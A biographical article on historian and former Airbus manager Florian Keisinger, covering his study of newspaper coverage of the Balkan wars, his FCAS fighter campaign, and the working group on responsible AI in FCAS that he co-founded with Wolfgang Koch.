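# Florian Keisinger: historian, Airbus manager and co-founder of the FCAS working group on responsible technology

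## Keisinger's career and the air combat programme he worked on

Florian Keisinger (born 1979) is a German historian and industry manager. He wrote his doctorate on how European newspapers judged wars in the Balkans, worked at the German parliament and the Federal Ministry of Finance, and joined the aircraft manufacturer Airbus in 2013. From 2018 to 2023 he led the company's campaign for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a Franco-German-Spanish programme for a new fighter aircraft, accompanying drones and a shared data network. With the physicist Wolfgang Koch he started a working group on the responsible use of new technologies in FCAS, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Since May 2025 he has run the association of German seaport operators.

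### University and public service

Keisinger did his doctoral research at the University of Tübingen, in a research centre named War Experiences (SFB 437). An SFB, or *Sonderforschungsbereich*, is a centre that the German Research Foundation funds for a limited term. He gave the centre as his address in *Uncivilised Wars in Civilised Europe?*, a project description on Kakanien Revisited, a website for research on central and south-eastern Europe.

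An early article from the same project, Keisinger's *Unzivilisierte Kriege im zivilisierten Europa?*, has only "Düsseldorf" beside his name. This could equally mean that he worked in the city or that he lived there, and his later biographies mention no post there.

According to European Forum Alpbach's *Florian Keisinger*, a speaker biography for the 2024 edition of the Austrian conference, he spent "some years in academia" and then worked at the German parliament and the Federal Ministry of Finance. FCAS Forum's *Experts panel*, the members' page on the working group's website, describes these jobs only as "a number of public-sector posts". Neither biography gives dates or duties, so it is unclear whether he worked in parliament for a single member, a party group or the administration. He held both posts before moving to Airbus in 2013.

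### Airbus and the work of a campaign

Keisinger was in charge of the FCAS campaign at Airbus. In the aerospace industry, a campaign is the sustained effort to win a customer for a product. For a fighter that does not yet exist, the customer is a group of governments, and the campaign extends to everyone whose consent they need: ministries, members of parliament, the armed forces, research institutes, the press and the wider public. This job is separate from running the programme or designing the aircraft. According to the FCAS Forum, Bruno Fichefeux became head of FCAS at Airbus in 2018, and Thomas Grohs was its chief architect.

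German politics made that task delicate, because a company that wanted Germany to spend decades developing a combat aircraft faced many sceptics. In a 2020 article for a defence magazine, Keisinger and Koch described Germany's dealings with military matters as sensitive. They wrote that German combat missions were neither conceivable nor politically feasible at that time, and that the controversy over military engagement had historical reasons and was right in principle.

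Keisinger had already worked with an outside group of that kind. In May 2016 Airbus and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party, jointly published a brochure on air travel and the environment, Bartz's *Oben Ihr Flugbegleiter* (2016). The imprint lists Keisinger, at the company's Berlin office, as the sole contact for Airbus. The brochure grew out of a dialogue the year before, in which about fifty specialists held three rounds of talks on decarbonising air transport. The talks ended with a list of points on which the two sides agreed and disagreed.

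Some of the content was awkward for an aircraft manufacturer. German environment agency figures for 2014 showed that aircraft emitted 211 grams of greenhouse gases per passenger-kilometre, compared with 142 for cars, 41 for long-distance trains and 32 for coaches. In a joint editorial, the Airbus chief executive, Tom Enders, and the foundation's Ralf Fücks conceded that growth in air traffic was exceeding the savings from more efficient aircraft. An Airbus manager and a Green politician argued over bans on night flights. Other pages were more favourable to the company, including a long illustrated feature on a laboratory that was trying to make aviation fuel from algae. Airbus had contributed four million euros to the laboratory.

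The imprint shows only that Keisinger was the contact. It is not known who conceived the dialogue or how much of it he organised. But the method resembles the one Airbus later used for FCAS, when it again held discussions with outsiders, including critics, and published the results.

By his own account, Keisinger wanted his later work on the FCAS Forum to build the debate about responsible technology into the system's design "from the outset" and to give it a European dimension. Fichefeux was more direct about the company's interest. He thought that a defence project of this size could succeed only if members of the wider public took part, above all those with "a more critical perspective". The two motives are different but compatible, because a debate about ethics can change a design and also make it easier to defend in public. Keisinger's post gave him a professional reason to care about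 both effects.

### After the campaign

Keisinger led the FCAS campaign until 2023. By 2024 he was Head of Policy Planning and Speechwriter to the CEO of Airbus Defence and Space, according to the European Forum Alpbach. Airbus' *Chief Executive Officer* lists Michael Schoellhorn as head of the division; he is also president of BDLI, the German aerospace industry association. Throughout these years Keisinger wrote on political and historical subjects for German and Swiss media.

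In May 2025 he left the defence industry and succeeded Daniel Hosseus as *Hauptgeschäftsführer*, or chief managing director, of the Zentralverband der deutschen Seehafenbetriebe (ZDS, *Jahresbericht 2024/2025*, 2025). In the report's editorial, Angela Titzrath, the association's president at the time, welcomed his experience in the defence sector. The ZDS is both a trade association and an employers' association. It told the Bundestag's transport committee that it had about 150 member companies handling cargo in more than 20 German ports (ZDS, 2023). In June 2026 the Bundestag lobby register (2026) still listed him as one of the association's nine lobbyists.

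Keisinger's work on ports overlaps with his earlier work in aerospace. In an interview with the shipping magazine Schiff&Hafen (2025), he named the ports' role in military logistics as one of his five priorities, alongside infrastructure, industrial competitiveness, the energy transition and the future of port work. He argued that the ports should become hubs for moving troops and equipment, and that the same reinforced storage area could carry tanks or wind turbines. He recalled from his time in aerospace that drone flights over sensitive sites had become common, and complained that Germany lacked both effective countermeasures and clear rules on who should take them. The main financial demand was 15 billion euros for the seaports, or three per cent of the federal government's 500-billion-euro infrastructure fund.

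In the interview, Keisinger also discussed the automation of civilian work. A tour of the Altenwerder container terminal in Hamburg had surprised him because its processes seemed more advanced than those he had seen at the Airbus plant in nearby Finkenwerder. He said that, as a historian, he had usually found that what first looked like a great disruption was, in hindsight, part of a longer continuity.

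Table.Media published Keisinger's *The illusion of clean high-tech warfare*, a warning against enthusiasm for AI in weapons, in December 2025. He had then been working for the ports for seven months, and he wrote as an outside author, no longer employed by a company that sold combat aircraft. His portrait photograph with the piece is credited to the ZDS. Table.Media's author page, *Florian Keisinger*, has one other piece by him, on Andreas Fulda's *When China Attacks*, a book about the consequences of a military conflict in the Indo-Pacific.

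### What FCAS was meant to be

Germany and France agreed in 2017 to develop FCAS together, and Spain joined in 2019. The system was to enter service around 2040. The joint fighter project at its centre collapsed in 2026, so what follows describes the plan as it stood while Keisinger was campaigning for it.

Keisinger and Koch described FCAS as a "system of systems", a network in which the fighter was only one element. A new generation of combat aircraft would fly with unmanned aircraft called remote carriers, which would support the fighter independently. The Eurofighter, the French Rafale and the A400M transport plane, all already in service, would join them, as would the Eurodrone, a large European drone still in development. All the data from these machines would flow into the combat cloud, a shared data store and network that would also link to forces on land, at sea and in space.

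Airbus led the German side and Dassault, the maker of the Rafale, led the French side. Keisinger and Koch considered this pairing especially important because states and companies would have to plan together, on a scale Europe had not attempted before, even in areas of military technology that they normally keep to themselves. The two men also wanted to bring in research institutes, suppliers and start-ups that had never worked on armaments.

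They grouped the expected disputes under three words that begin with E in German: ethics, operational readiness (*Einsatzbereitschaft*) and export. For readiness, they proposed developing some FCAS technologies through the European Defence Fund, which was due to start in 2021, so that the partners would develop a shared understanding of how they would use the system. Exports were difficult because arms sales carry more strategic and economic weight in France than in Germany. The plan was for a transnational body to decide on sales, and they urged Germany in particular to be constructive about it.

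The ethical dispute was about AI, partly because of the system's design. A pilot flying a fighter can hardly steer several other aircraft by hand, so software has to do most of that flying. Networked aircraft also collect far more data than a crew can sort in flight. Keisinger and Koch went further, claiming that without a high degree of automation FCAS would be ineffective by global standards and therefore pointless. They treated this as evident and gave no military scenario or figures to support it. The claim changed the debate considerably, because anyone who accepts it no longer asks whether such a system should use AI, only how an automated decision can remain a human one.

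Others involved in the programme also saw AI as the new element. Ulrike Franke, who researches drones and military AI at the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, expected FCAS to use technologies of "a whole different quality to previous ones", and called for carefully weighing their advantages and disadvantages. Grohs, speaking as an engineer on the FCAS Forum, described a conflict for engineers, who want to make full use of the available technology when what is technically possible may be ethically or legally unacceptable. He hoped for guidelines that his team could apply while building the system.

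### Wolfgang Koch and Fraunhofer FKIE

Koch, Keisinger's partner in the working group, studied physics and mathematics at the technical university in Aachen and took his doctorate there in theoretical physics, according to a biography published by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung. He later qualified as a professor at the University of Bonn, where he teaches computer science. He is also chief scientist of the Fraunhofer Institute for Communication, Information Processing and Ergonomics (FKIE), where he works on digital technology for defence and security. The institute is part of the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large organisation for applied research.

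Koch specialises in sensor data fusion, which combines readings from several instruments into a single picture. A radar may measure an aircraft's distance well but reveal little about its type, while a camera may show the type but give only a rough distance. Fusion software uses both to estimate what the object is and where it is heading, and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. Koch headed the institute's department for this work for many years. The combat cloud depends on the same technique, applied to many aircraft at once, so his field is close to the technical core of FCAS.

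He has also represented his subject in NATO's Science and Technology Organization and is a fellow of the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers. On the FCAS Forum he said the working group interested him because of a research problem, namely how engineers can build into a technical system both ethically relevant knowledge about human beings and the knowledge of how to make the system achieve its goals. According to the same page, Koch has driven research projects on the digital transformation of the armed forces, and he joined the debate on responsible AI expecting the armed forces to use AI.

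## The doctoral study: newspapers and "uncivilised" war in the Balkans

Ferdinand Schöningh of Paderborn published Keisinger's doctoral thesis in 2008 as a 201-page book, *Unzivilisierte Kriege im zivilisierten Europa?* ("Uncivilised wars in civilised Europe?"), in a series on war in history. Keisinger studied what German, English and Irish journalists wrote about the wars in south-eastern Europe between 1876 and 1913, and how their writing influenced public opinion and politics.

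Most of these wars were fought over the European lands of the Ottoman Empire. Serbia and then Russia fought the empire from 1876, Serbia and Bulgaria fought each other in 1885, and Greece and the Ottomans went to war over Crete in 1897. In the First Balkan War, from October 1912 to May 1913, Serbia, Montenegro, Greece and Bulgaria took most of the empire's remaining territory in Europe. Bulgaria then fought Serbia and Greece over the captured territory in the Second Balkan War, which ended in August 1913.

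Contemporaries called the dispute over the future of these lands the Eastern Question. The great powers tried to settle it at the Congress of Berlin in 1878, where they returned Macedonia to Ottoman rule. Zlatko Kudelić (2011), who reviewed the book for the Croatian journal *Časopis za suvremenu povijest*, reports that Keisinger traced the later wars to the failure of that settlement. The governments of the new Balkan states were trying to match their borders to the areas where their own peoples lived.

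Many observers thought these wars different in kind from those further west. In his project description on Kakanien Revisited, Keisinger quoted a writer in *The Times* who saw "whole nations" marching to battle in October 1912, and one in the unionist *Irish Times* who called the Balkan Wars "the most horrible wars of modern times". Others compared them to the Thirty Years War. Keisinger accepted that the fighting had an ethnic character and aimed at the physical destruction of the enemy, including civilians, and that both the Ottoman and Balkan governments tolerated armed bands of volunteers. He wanted to know how editors interpreted this violence.

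### Twenty-one papers and very little news

*Erfahrung, Erinnerung, Herrschaft*, Freytag's (2017) survey of research on war and the military in the nineteenth century, reports that Keisinger used 21 newspapers and journals of different political leanings. They included the Catholic *Germania*, the conservative *Kreuzzeitung*, *The Times*, the *Daily Telegraph* and *Irish Freedom*. He also used accounts by western observers, some of whom had been on the battlefields in uniform. He chose the three countries because they were largely at peace during the period, though Freytag remarked that accepting this takes a little generosity, given the colonial wars and the Irish revolution.

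The book has three parts of three chapters each. The first covers the power of the press to shape a picture of reality, its ties to political parties and war correspondents' working conditions. The second compares German and English writing on the danger of a general war, the future of Ottoman Europe and the atrocities. The third is about Ireland, and an epilogue covers the European war that journalists expected.

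The chapter on correspondents is important, though only 10 pages long. Most correspondents collected news in the capitals and at the main military headquarters, where officials censored it, rather than reporting what they had seen themselves. They then sent it home over poor connections. Editors often did not know what was going on, but they had columns to fill and war sold newspapers, so they printed speculation as fact. With so little reliable news to contradict them, commentators could fit events to whatever view of the Eastern Question they already held.

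*Reconsidering Perceptions of the Balkan Wars (1912-3) in British War Correspondence* (Cameron, 2023) describes the censorship British reporters faced. The Ottoman War Office required telegrams to Istanbul to be in French, which many reporters barely knew. Near the front, officials read each telegram in duplicate and struck out anything unfavourable to Turkey. The Bulgarian censors were professors from Sofia who treated reporters courteously, although Serbian censorship was notoriously harsh. Cameron thinks resentment of the Ottoman rules helps explain why correspondents favoured the Balkan allies. If so, censorship also biased the coverage, regardless of an editor's politics.

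### The dispute with Todorova

Keisinger argued against the historian Maria Todorova. In *Imagining the Balkans* (1997), she used the term balkanism for a lasting, disparaging western way of speaking about the Balkans as half civilised and half oriental. In her account, it grew from the eighteenth century onwards, and the Balkan Wars and the First World War gave it its final, negative form. She thought it had changed little since, and pointed to western journalists of the 1990s who mistook the wars in the former Yugoslavia for a new Balkan war.

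Keisinger found that disparaging passages about the region alternated with favourable ones, and that a commentator's political standpoint best predicted which kind appeared. If one such discourse had governed western reporting, papers of opposite politics should have carried much the same picture, decade after decade.

He attributed this to the Eastern Question. Journalists followed even the small war of 1897 because they were interested in its bearing on Europe as a whole. In England, the debate of 1876 to 1878 touched on the country's future as an imperial power. Conservatives who thought the Ottoman Empire kept Europe at peace had reason to think badly of the states attacking it, while liberals who wanted independent nation states in its place had reason to support them. Each camp assigned guilt for atrocities accordingly.

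| Papers | Ottoman rule in Europe | Main blame for atrocities |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative German and English | Preserve it, with reforms at most | The Balkan states |
| Irish unionist | Preserve it | The Balkan states |
| English liberal | End it and create nation states | The Ottomans |
| Irish nationalist | End it and create nation states | The Ottomans |

These are tendencies over nearly four decades, and there were exceptions. Keisinger thought opinion varied most in England. *The Times*, usually pro-Ottoman, sided with the Balkan allies in 1912. Cameron's references for this include Keisinger's later chapter on the two Balkan Wars, in Geppert, Mulligan and Rose's *The Wars before the Great War* (2015). In that year, at least, party allegiance was a poorer guide to English coverage than the table suggests.

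Keisinger also disagreed with one of Todorova's critics, the German historian Holm Sundhaussen. Sundhaussen accused her of using her sources selectively, and regarded the Balkans as a forgotten part of Europe in which the West had taken little interest. Keisinger replied that a glance at the newspapers was enough to disprove this supposed lack of interest. But he conceded that they were interested only during periods of war and violence, which supports Todorova's case. Readers who hear about a region only when people are killing each other there are likely to associate it with killing, even if their newspaper supports one of the sides.

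The variety that Keisinger found rules out the claim that western papers were always and everywhere hostile to the Balkans. It does less to undermine the claim that writers of all parties drew on the same images, because editors who supported different sides could still agree that the whole region was backward and brutal. Freytag read the book as showing that this image of south-eastern Europe remained common to conservative and liberal papers, and he thought the Irish chapters changed the overall impression only slightly.

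Todorova argued that the atrocities of the Balkan Wars sealed the negative image of the Balkans, and that a 1914 report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made them widely known. Keisinger's study ends in 1913, so he could show that opinion was still divided until then, but not whether a fixed image formed afterwards.

Cameron's more recent evidence partly supports both Keisinger and Todorova. British correspondents in 1912 praised the Bulgarian army for its planning and efficiency, and Maurice Baring of *The Times* called the Bulgarians "businesslike, brisk, capable, tough and strong". This is hard to reconcile with a consistent contempt for the Balkans. But many of the same writers described the Turks as ignorant and lazy and blamed Islam for holding them back. They reported Ottoman massacres, though they often admitted they had witnessed none. Meanwhile, British consuls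 in Macedonia were telling London that the Balkan allies were systematically killing Muslims. So the coverage still showed contempt, but in this war mainly for the Ottomans. On balance, Keisinger qualified Todorova's thesis but did not refute it.

Kudelić was more impressed than Freytag by the challenge to Todorova. He thought Keisinger had re-examined assumptions that scholars no longer questioned, and hoped the book would start a debate across disciplines and draw Croatian historians' attention to research in German. Stefan Goebel (2010) reviewed the book for the *Journal of Military History*, and Eugene Michail listed it among his references in *The Balkan Wars in Western Historiography, 1912–2012*.

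Research on the French press supports the central finding. In *The Balkan Wars from Contemporary Perception to Historic Memory*, edited by Boeckh and Rutar (2016), Nicolas Pitsos found that French newspapers also interpreted the wars according to their ideology, influenced by domestic quarrels such as the Dreyfus Affair. Boeckh and Rutar observed that scholars had done comparatively little since Todorova to test the stereotypes against evidence.

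### Ireland and the Balkan example

Keisinger described Ireland as a European "borderland" that, like the Balkans, was in a long struggle for independence from a foreign power. Germans and English people saw the Eastern Question as a danger to peace, but Irish nationalists saw it as a chance to create their own state and regarded the Balkan Wars as wars of national liberation. Irish unionists, who wanted to remain within the United Kingdom, shared the English conservatives' preference for the Ottoman Empire.

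Although the nationalists did not all agree about the Balkans, Keisinger concluded that radical separatists and moderates were less sharply divided in the decades before the Irish revolution than Irish historians had claimed. This finding does not depend on whether he was right about Todorova.

He returned to the subject in *The Irish Question and the Balkan Crisis* (2016), a chapter in Boeckh and Rutar's volume. Irish journalists, he argued, saw the war as a model for their own fight for independence and used the crisis for political ends. The Balkan states had shown that "small and allegedly weak countries could free themselves from foreign occupation". Cameron quotes these words to explain why the example worried policymakers in London. A correspondent for the *Illustrated London News* made the same connection with less sympathy, comparing the Balkan states to "half a dozen Irelands clamouring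 for Home Rule or separation".

Both later chapters appeared after Keisinger had joined Airbus. The contributor notes in the two volumes mention only that he "works for an international company".

### Contained war and its exceptions

In the epilogue of his 2008 book, Keisinger discussed the great European war that journalists thought inevitable, though none of them could accurately predict what it would be like. Many military strategists took the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905 as a model for offensive warfare. Some journalists hoped that a European war would spare private property and civilian settlements, because Europe had spent two centuries civilising its wars. German writers credited the great powers with this achievement, but events in the Balkans led English journalists to doubt that it would last.

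English writers also used the Ottoman defeat of 1912 to argue about armaments. Conservatives thought Turkey had lost because it had fallen behind in armaments, and they wanted Britain to build up its forces. Liberals answered that modern war depended more on the strategic and intellectual ability of commanders, and they also cited Turkey as proof.

German middle-class papers approved of irregular units and presented war as a national duty and a matter of honour for the whole people. Keisinger found that they did not condemn the way the Balkan wars were fought. This is hard to reconcile with how readily German conservatives blamed the Balkan states for atrocities, unless editors deplored particular massacres while admiring the mobilisation behind them.

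Freytag thought that the epilogue did not quite belong in the book because it opened a new line of inquiry. Keisinger returned to its subject fifteen years later in *Kolonialkriege und Holocaust* (Keisinger, 2023), a three-page guest commentary for the foreign policy journal *WeltTrends*. The commentary discussed an article on nineteenth-century African wars by Dieter Langewiesche, a historian at Tübingen, where Keisinger took his doctorate.

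The commentary depends on the concept of contained war (*gehegter Krieg*). In such a war the armies seek a quick decision in battle, largely respect the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and aim to defeat the enemy without destroying him. Langewiesche regards this containment as one of the great achievements of nineteenth-century Europe. In earlier centuries, armies there had laid waste to whole regions. Keisinger agreed that containment was the general rule, except in the Balkan wars of liberation and the colonial wars in Africa.

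The rule was also under strain in western Europe. Freytag discusses research by Heidi Mehrkens on the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, which she placed between the older wars of governments and the newer wars of whole peoples. French civilians took up arms as irregulars, the Germans used hostages to protect their transports, and the war ended in long sieges. The war still differed from those in the Balkans, but the contrast is less sharp than it appears in a short commentary.

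In Africa, British, French and German officers treated plunder and deliberate violence against civilians as legitimate, although both were outlawed in Europe. They knew they were breaking their own rules. They justified it by a "civilising mission", which Keisinger called decidedly racist. In their view, local resistance had to be crushed before a new, peaceful order could be built. He saw the same approach in the western missions in Iraq and Afghanistan, with comparably disastrous results.

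He did not think that racism alone explained the cruelty. Following Langewiesche, he argued that the Europeans had arrived while African states were still forming, which involved countless wars, as it had elsewhere. Whole families often went into battle together, making it hard to tell soldiers from civilians. He therefore saw colonial violence as partly a response to the kind of war the Europeans found. This argument needs care, because the officers themselves claimed that they were only adapting to an especially cruel way of fighting. African warfare before colonisation can explain some of their conduct, but the Europeans had still chosen to conquer.

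The First World War showed that Europeans had been wrong to think that law had tamed war for good. In this respect, Keisinger wrote, the colonial wars anticipated the European wars of the twentieth century. But he rejected a direct line from them to the Holocaust, for two reasons. Unlimited war returned to France and Britain as well, and neither country murdered the Jews. Colonial armies also ultimately had a military aim, to permanently remove the enemy's ability to fight, which made their wars fundamentally different from the systematic murder of Europe's Jews. In his 2025 article on AI, Keisinger warned that the idea that technology could make war clean was an illusion, related to the earlier belief that law had tamed it.

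Keisinger was entering a bitter dispute that, by his account, the postcolonial theorist Achille Mbembe had started and the historian Dirk Moses had sharpened. Moses had compared German remembrance of the Holocaust to a "catechism" that ruled out any comparison with colonialism and racism. The comparative approach was older than this dispute. Moses had edited *Empire, Colony and Genocide* in 2008, and a reviewer in *Rezensionen* (2009), the review section of the journal *Peripherie*, criticised German remembrance for tending to push the genocide onto "others", a separate category of Nazi criminals. Such critics use comparison to ask what the crime had to do with the rest of German and European history. This need not diminish German guilt, the danger Keisinger had in mind when he recalled the German historians' dispute of the 1980s over comparing the Holocaust with the Soviet gulag.

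His first reason shows that colonial violence was not enough to produce the Holocaust, but it could still have contributed in combination with conditions peculiar to Germany. One such condition may be Germany's military culture between 1871 and 1945, which Neder (2019) discusses in a review article, *In Search of the 'German Way of Fighting'*.

The second reason is weaker as he stated it. Earlier in the commentary he had written that the aim in the Balkans, as in the colonial wars, was to annihilate the enemy. He also did not mention the German war against the Herero and Nama in South West Africa, now Namibia, where the German commander, Lothar von Trotha, gave an order that went well beyond destroying the enemy's ability to fight. In October 1904, after the main battle against the Herero, he ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man found within the colony's borders, armed or unarmed, and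 to drive out the women and children. In 2021 the German government acknowledged the killings as genocide.

Even so, the Herero had been at war with Germany, whereas the Jews of Europe were not a military opponent, and the Nazi state sought them out across the continent to murder them. That difference supports Keisinger's rejection of a direct line, but it leaves open how much colonial ideas and practices influenced the Nazis.

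## The working group with Wolfgang Koch: founding, members and results

Two proposals led to the working group. Fraunhofer FKIE wanted the national plan for FCAS technology to include "ethically aligned engineering", and Airbus suggested founding a joint group on responsibility for technology. A timeline in *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* (Koch and Grohs 2023) dates both to January 2019 and lists an event the same month on AI and the military with the German foreign and defence ministries and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. It credits the proposal for a joint group to Airbus as a company, so it is unclear whether the idea was Keisinger's own.

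The customer had apparently asked for something similar. *Von Friedensethik, politischen Dilemmata und menschlicher Würde*, by the theologian Ellen Ueberschär, quotes a clause from the defence ministry's concept study for FCAS, which Airbus and Dassault were carrying out. The clause required people from different parts of society to follow the technical development from an ethical and legal point of view. Keisinger and Koch did not mention the clause when they explained on the group's website why they had founded the group. If Ueberschär was right, the group also met a requirement of the programme.

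### Bad Aibling and the public launch

The group first met on 26 September 2019 in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols*, the list of meetings on the group's website, records 21 participants. Koch, Keisinger and Yvonne Hofstetter, a lawyer, IT entrepreneur and author, had fifteen minutes to present their idea. Thomas Grohs of Airbus then explained FCAS, and Colonel Jörg Rauber of the defence ministry set out what the armed forces needed from it. The afternoon talks covered Europe's place in the world, international law and, in Ueberschär's talk, the ethical limits of new technology. The participants agreed to work openly and to concentrate on engineering.

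Hofstetter's place on the agenda suggests that she helped develop the idea, but it is unclear what she contributed. She does not appear in any later list of participants, did not speak at the public launch, and was not among the 18 members named under a joint article in autumn 2020. She may have attended an online meeting in April 2020, for which there is no list. It is also unclear why she left.

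Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE presented the group to the public on 14 May 2020 in a one-hour online discussion. Keisinger and Koch moderated, and the six speakers came from the two ministries, Airbus, research and theology. Janes (2020), a defence news service, reported that the group had 17 experts and would last as long as the FCAS programme. Koch called FCAS the first defence programme in history to have an ethical dimension from the start. On the website, he and Keisinger limited the claim to major defence projects in the Federal Republic of Germany.

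### Who took part

In FCAS Forum's *Interview with Prof. Reimund Neugebauer, President of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, and Dirk Hoke*, Hoke, then head of Airbus Defence and Space, said the founders first looked for members among the people who would prepare and decide on FCAS, above all in the defence ministry. They were determined to include the Foreign Office as well, and also invited experts from foundations, universities and think tanks.

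Of the 30 people listed for the working group's meeting in October 2020, 11 worked for the ministries, the air force or the foreign intelligence service (BND), and four for Airbus. The 11 included General Ansgar Rieks, deputy chief of the air force, and Bruno Kahl, president of the BND. The researchers included Ulrike Franke, the political scientist Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich, Christian Mölling of the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), and Anja Dahlmann, who studied the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

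The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats, sent staff to most meetings. The Heinrich Böll Foundation attended from 2021, and the liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation in 2023. Besides Ueberschär, the theologians included Hartwig von Schubert, a former military chaplain. The novelist Nora Bossong joined in 2020 and gave an outsider's view of the discussion at her first listed meeting. The group also included peace researchers, but no organisation campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons appears in the lists.

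Keisinger mainly chaired the group and represented it in public. The published agendas list him as welcoming participants, giving updates with Koch and helping to sum up. After the first presentation of the idea, they list no talk by him on ethics, law or technology. The minutes rarely name speakers in the discussions, so it is impossible to tell what he argued. He and Koch also hosted an online talk show on FCAS for the international summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023.

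### Seven meetings

Koch and Grohs counted seven meetings up to March 2023:

| Date | Place | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Bad Aibling | Purpose of the group; decision to work openly |
| April 2020 | Online | Decision to concentrate on standards and certification |
| October 2020 | Berlin | Threats up to 2040, conscience, values in engineering, France and Spain |
| April 2021 | Online | Paper by Airbus engineers; decision to build an AI demonstrator |
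| October 2021 | Berlin | UN talks on autonomous weapons; demonstrator scenario |
| October 2022 | Berlin | Building the law of war into AI; demonstrator |
| March 2023 | Berlin | Lessons from Ukraine; second version of the demonstrator |

In October 2020, Sarah Spiekermann, a specialist in value-based engineering from Vienna, asked whether FCAS was about protection or power. She was told that it needed both, according to FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020). Another participant objected that her method would only produce another industry list of principles. A request afterwards for more discussion time met with the reply that later meetings should each have a central theme.

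The Airbus engineers met a similar objection in April 2021, after they had tested possible uses of AI in FCAS against a European Union questionnaire of 131 questions. According to FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021), one participant thought the questionnaire so general that it applied equally to Facebook and self-driving cars. Engineers could not derive a design from it. In October 2021 someone asked what the ethical challenge in the demonstrator scenario was. This was a basic question for a group that had existed for two years, and a separate workshop on the concept of ethics in FCAS did not take place until January 2023.

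In March 2023, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, the retired American general Ben Hodges presented four theses on future war, which FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) summarises. One was that soldiers fight better when they follow ethical guidelines, though in the discussion cohesion and trust in superiors seemed to matter more. Another was that simple new technologies threaten sophisticated older ones. This raises a question about a fighter due in 2040, but the minutes contain no discussion of it.

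### Promises and results

Keisinger and Koch had promised two meetings a year. The group met twice in both 2020 and 2021, but only once in 2022. They had also promised to publish the results, and the website has minutes for the five meetings from October 2020 onwards. For the first meeting it has only an agenda and a list of participants, and it does not list the April 2020 meeting.

The minutes became shorter and less informative over time. FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) includes the question of whether an AI must understand a legal rule or need only act in accordance with it. The minutes of March 2023 repeat this question, and a comparison with the Patriot air defence system, in almost the same words. Either the discussion had hardly progressed in five months, or whoever wrote the later minutes reused the earlier text.

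The attempt to bring in the partner countries largely failed. In October 2020 everyone who spoke on the subject wanted France and Spain to take part, and one participant warned that the French would feel excluded if they were invited too late. John Reyels of the Foreign Office advised against burdening the partners with Germany's domestic arguments. In April 2021 the organisers postponed the invitations to the autumn because they did not want the first contact to be online.

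Colonel Luis Villar of the Spanish defence ministry attended the October 2021 meeting. According to the minutes (FCAS Forum, 2021), Spain intended to take a larger part in the discussion, but the lists for the next two meetings contain no Spanish participant. No French official is recorded at any meeting. France had its own procedures for the subject, including a defence ethics committee, which published an opinion on autonomous weapons in April 2021. In June 2021, France and Germany submitted a joint paper to the UN talks, proposing that states renounce lethal weapons operating completely outside a human chain of command. The European debate Keisinger had hoped for within the group did not happen, even though agreement with France on the substance was possible.

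The group's most ambitious promise was to influence the aircraft and its software. Keisinger and Koch wanted the group to determine ethical guidelines based on international law and ensure that engineers implemented them. Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* gave the demonstrator the similarly ambitious aim of laying the foundations for the certification and ethical approval of FCAS.

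There is no public evidence that the group's advice changed a requirement for FCAS. In 2021 FCAS had few detailed specifications to change, because the partners were still reducing ten possible architectures to two or three. Koch and Grohs ended their timeline with a new technology roadmap due in July 2023 and asked whether it would implement the group's insights. The members probably influenced the demonstrator, however. In April 2021 one of them wanted its conditions to change during the exercise, as they do for a pilot, and the scenario Koch and Grohs showed two years later was "dynamic".

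The group and its members did produce a number of publications, most of which are on the website under FCAS Forum's *Articles & Interviews*:

- *Ethics of defence* (2020), a joint article in which 18 named members called for the debate on responsibility to accompany technical development from the beginning.
- A white paper by Airbus engineers, *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, on possible uses of AI in the system.
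- An article by Koch and Keisinger in the journal *Wehrtechnik*, on responsibility as a design principle.
- An article by Bossong, Rieks and Koch in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in January 2022, on a European way of using AI in defence.
- An anthology on responsibility and AI in the German armed forces, which the Konrad Adenauer Foundation published in 2023 and to which many members contributed.
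- A chapter by Koch and Keisinger on implementing responsible AI, in Schraagen's *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*.

The demonstrator, a simulation in which users decide on targets with the help of AI, was the only technical product.

### Independence

Fraunhofer FKIE announced "an independent panel of experts" in May 2020. Its members received no payment and answered only to their own conscience. These rules protected the outside experts from owing Airbus a favourable opinion in return for a fee. The rules mattered less for the Airbus managers and civil servants, who presumably attended as part of their jobs.

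Both founding organisations had an interest in FCAS going ahead. Airbus was the main German contractor, and Fraunhofer's defence institutes had joined the industrial consortium. Hoke said in his interview that FCAS had to be exportable if industry was to bear the cost, and that such a project would be hard to carry out without a public debate. Neugebauer, the president of the Fraunhofer Society, expected that proof of responsible AI in a defence project would also be "a huge gain for commercial applications".

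Keisinger had the most obvious conflict of interest. He was responsible for winning support for FCAS while co-leading the group that was to judge how its makers could use AI responsibly. If the group had called the project irresponsible, his main job would have become much harder. There is no sign that he suppressed criticism. Members were free to speak their minds, and after the October 2020 meeting he and Koch planned to send the minutes to all participants for approval. But the founders chose the members and ran the meetings. An independent chair would have removed the doubt created by Keisinger's dual role, with little downside for Airbus.

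Ueberschär described the group's difficulties from the inside. Her first concern was FCAS itself. It could tie up billions that Europe needed for the climate crisis, and she feared it might become the "Berlin airport" of the Franco-German arms industry, a reference to an airport notorious for its delays and costs. But authoritarian states were threatening the liberal order, and Germany owed allies such as Poland and Lithuania the means to defend them. She did not resolve this conflict.

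Her second concern was secrecy. To give useful advice, the members would have to know how the software would work, what the system was meant to do and what rules would govern its use. The authorities had good reasons to keep such information from them. Without it, the group would be limited to generalities and have little influence, and it could become an *Ethikwaschmaschine* ("ethics washing machine") for the project. She also asked where the group's legitimacy came from, since no parliament had appointed it, yet it hoped to influence a project under democratic control.

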